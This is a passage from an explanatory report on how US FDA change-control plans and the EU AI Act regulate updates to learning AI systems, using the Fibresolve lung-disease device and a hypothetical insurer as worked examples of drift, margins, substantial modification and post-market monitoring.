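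A margin can also let performance decline gradually. Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 80% and loses four points with each update. If the confidence limits are two points either side, every version passes when the manufacturer compares it only with the one before. But after three updates sensitivity has fallen to 68%, which would fail a comparison with the original. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one. The public summary of Fibresolve's plan mentions only the prior version. The two comparisons are identical for version 2, so the difference will matter only from version 3.

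If Imvaria wanted to replace "Inconclusive" with "IPF unlikely", so that doctors could skip further tests, it would need a new application. The new label would change what the device is for, and none of the three permitted changes covers that. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the summary of the original authorisation, states that the device can't be used to rule out IPF. This restriction makes medical sense because version 2 failed to flag 46 of the 83 patients who had the disease.

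### Few plans, and limited disclosure

Most AI devices have no such plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found one for only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. In a later study, Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers did not use plans and called this a "missed opportunity" (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). These findings don't show how many manufacturers without plans intended to update their models.

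The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the required performance. Fibresolve's summary lists the permitted changes and the requirement that new versions not be inferior, but it omits the ten-point margin, which appears in the article by Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues. A hospital that read only the summary could not tell how much worse a permitted update might be.

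Summaries of AI devices often leave out other information too. Of the summaries for all 168 devices, with or without plans, only 45.8% reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the people in the data, and 54.2% mentioned cybersecurity.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The insurer's assistant for motor and household claims is probably not high-risk, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

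None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under Article 111, most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. This protects owners from a sudden burden but also gives them a reason to put off improvements.

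Once the duties apply, Article 15 will require high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers (the companies that develop the systems or market them under their own name) will have to state each system's accuracy in its instructions. Where appropriate, they will also need measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

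Article 15 also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning, where a biased output influences the data the system later receives. Suppose the insurer sells health insurance to 500 healthy people who cost €400 a year each and 500 ill people who cost €1,600. The average cost is €1,000, but a faulty model estimates €1,200 and the insurer raises its price. If 200 healthy customers leave, the average cost of those who remain is €1,150. The model's estimate now looks nearly right, and retraining on the new data could drive away more healthy customers.

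A medical device can create a similar loop. If specialists take Fibresolve's output into account and Imvaria later trains the model on their diagnoses, the model learns partly from its own output. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible but does not specify how. Imvaria could, for example, train only on diagnoses that specialists made before seeing the output.

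Article 72 also requires post-market monitoring, in which providers systematically collect and analyse data on how a system performs in use. The drift tests described earlier can contribute to this. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

### When a change needs a new assessment in Europe

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires another one after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines in a way that comes down to this:

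substantial modification = unplanned change AND (effect on compliance OR new intended purpose)

Under Article 43, if a system keeps learning, changes that the provider set out in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Annex IV requires the provider to describe in detail these changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

The health insurer could describe monthly retraining on new claims, with limits on how much prices may change and a fixed set of test cases. Retraining within those limits would not need a new assessment. Using the model to decide which claims to reject would be a new purpose that the first assessment did not cover.

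Responsibility for a system can also pass to an organization that modifies it. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), which proposes better records for fine-tuned models, notes that under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A hospital that retrained a diagnostic model well beyond the original plan could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties.

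### Who decides, and on what evidence

The FDA reviews the plan, and the manufacturer then decides whether each update fits it. In the EU, providers will assess most Annex III systems themselves. For medical devices, the independent body that checks the product under medical-device law will also check that it complies with the AI Act. The health insurer could therefore approve its own list of planned changes, but Imvaria would need an outside assessment to sell Fibresolve in Europe.

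The American guidance is more specific about testing. It asks for pass marks, statistical methods and test data that developers keep separate from training data. The AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy but, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* points out, doesn't prescribe how to measure it. Monitoring will be a general legal duty for high-risk systems in the EU, whereas the FDA's guidance on change plans only recommends it. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the FDA also covered monitoring for drift in draft guidance in 2025. The FDA can require more for a particular device, as it did when it ordered a post-launch study of Fibresolve's performance.

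Neither the FDA nor the EU explicitly asks how often planned retraining will produce a bad model. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* argues that the accuracy of a retrained system is a property of the training recipe, because testing one version doesn't show how accurate the next will be. If a recipe has a 5% chance of producing an unacceptable model each week, independent of other weeks, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. A reviewer who knew how often a recipe produces unacceptable models could judge how important it is for the test before each release to catch them.

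### Security fixes and changes by a supplier

In the United States, a security patch that does not significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs no new application. The manufacturer documents and releases it, and US law requires makers of internet-connected devices to fix critical flaws as soon as possible. A fix that retrains the model might need a new application unless the manufacturer has a plan that allows training on new data, as Imvaria does for Fibresolve. If an attacker could hide signs of disease by adding a faint pattern to a scan, Imvaria could train the model to resist the pattern, but the new version would still have to pass all the agreed tests.

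The AI Act has no general exemption for urgent security fixes. A small patch won't usually count as a substantial modification, but an unplanned retraining might. If a system no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. If the correction needs a new assessment, the provider may have to switch off the affected feature until that is done. A provider can reduce this delay by including security retraining, and the tests for it, in the original list of planned changes.

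A supplier's update is harder to plan for. If a medical device relies on a rented language model and the supplier replaces that model, the device's manufacturer is still responsible for the change. The manufacturer also can't easily describe the change in advance, because it doesn't know what the next model will be like.

The FDA is still considering how to regulate AI systems that change after approval. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises the agency's discussion paper of 18 August 2026, which contains 26 questions about medical devices that use generative AI. One topic is master files, which could let a model supplier give the FDA confidential information without showing it to the device's manufacturer. Another is updates to models from other companies, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. The FDA's *Considerations for the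 Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* set a deadline of 19 October for comments and stressed that the paper does not change policy.

In the EU, Article 25 will require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Some free and open-source components are exempt. The contract can require notice of every model change, but a provider may struggle to enforce that requirement without a way to verify which model is in use. A manufacturer that runs a pinned copy of an open model avoids this problem but has to maintain that copy.

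### Too narrow to learn, or too loose to protect

Some critics consider approving changes in advance too restrictive for systems that learn. The FDA recommends that plans contain only a limited number of specific changes. In its patient-monitor example, retraining unexpectedly lets the model predict a crisis before it begins, but the manufacturer can't offer this potentially life-saving function without a new application. The FDA replies that most new uses would be hard to judge in advance. This argument is strong because a test of how well a monitor detects a crisis doesn't show how well it predicts one. The FDA is also willing to consider automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them.

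Plans can also be too loose. Fibresolve's new version passed a test on the same 300 patients as the old version. Their scans and diagnoses dated from 2005 to 2018, and the FDA had already doubted whether results from these patients would hold for modern scans. It had also disagreed with how the original study measured success and found only a "small probable benefit". Testing the new version on the same patients did not resolve the doubt about older scans.

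Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the system independently, but argue that comparing versions on known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every update. Such comparisons make small differences easier to detect, but reusing the same cases weakens the test. If a manufacturer tries 20 inadequate models and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one will pass is 64%. Nothing suggests that Imvaria did this. To address the risk, the FDA asks manufacturers in its guidance to keep developers away from the test data. Adding new patients to that data over time would also help.

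*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) examines language models used as judges, which grade another model's answers to choose updates. The FDA's guidance on change plans also sets no standard for how accurate such a judge must be. If the judge and the new model share a blind spot, the judge may rate a worse version higher. The article proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update a judge has selected.

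In the EU, a provider that assesses its own system could describe its planned changes so broadly that they would cover almost any retraining. Annex IV limits this by requiring detail, and authorities can inspect the documents, but for many systems no outsider will have to approve the description before sales begin.

The FDA may accept more uncertainty before approving generative AI devices in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Independent clinicians could, for example, review a sample of real cases. Suppose an update causes a serious error in one case in 1,000, the device handles 5,000 cases a week, and clinicians check 100 of them. Even if they recognised every error they saw, they would need ten weeks on average to see the first one, and about 50 patients would have received a wrong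 result by then.
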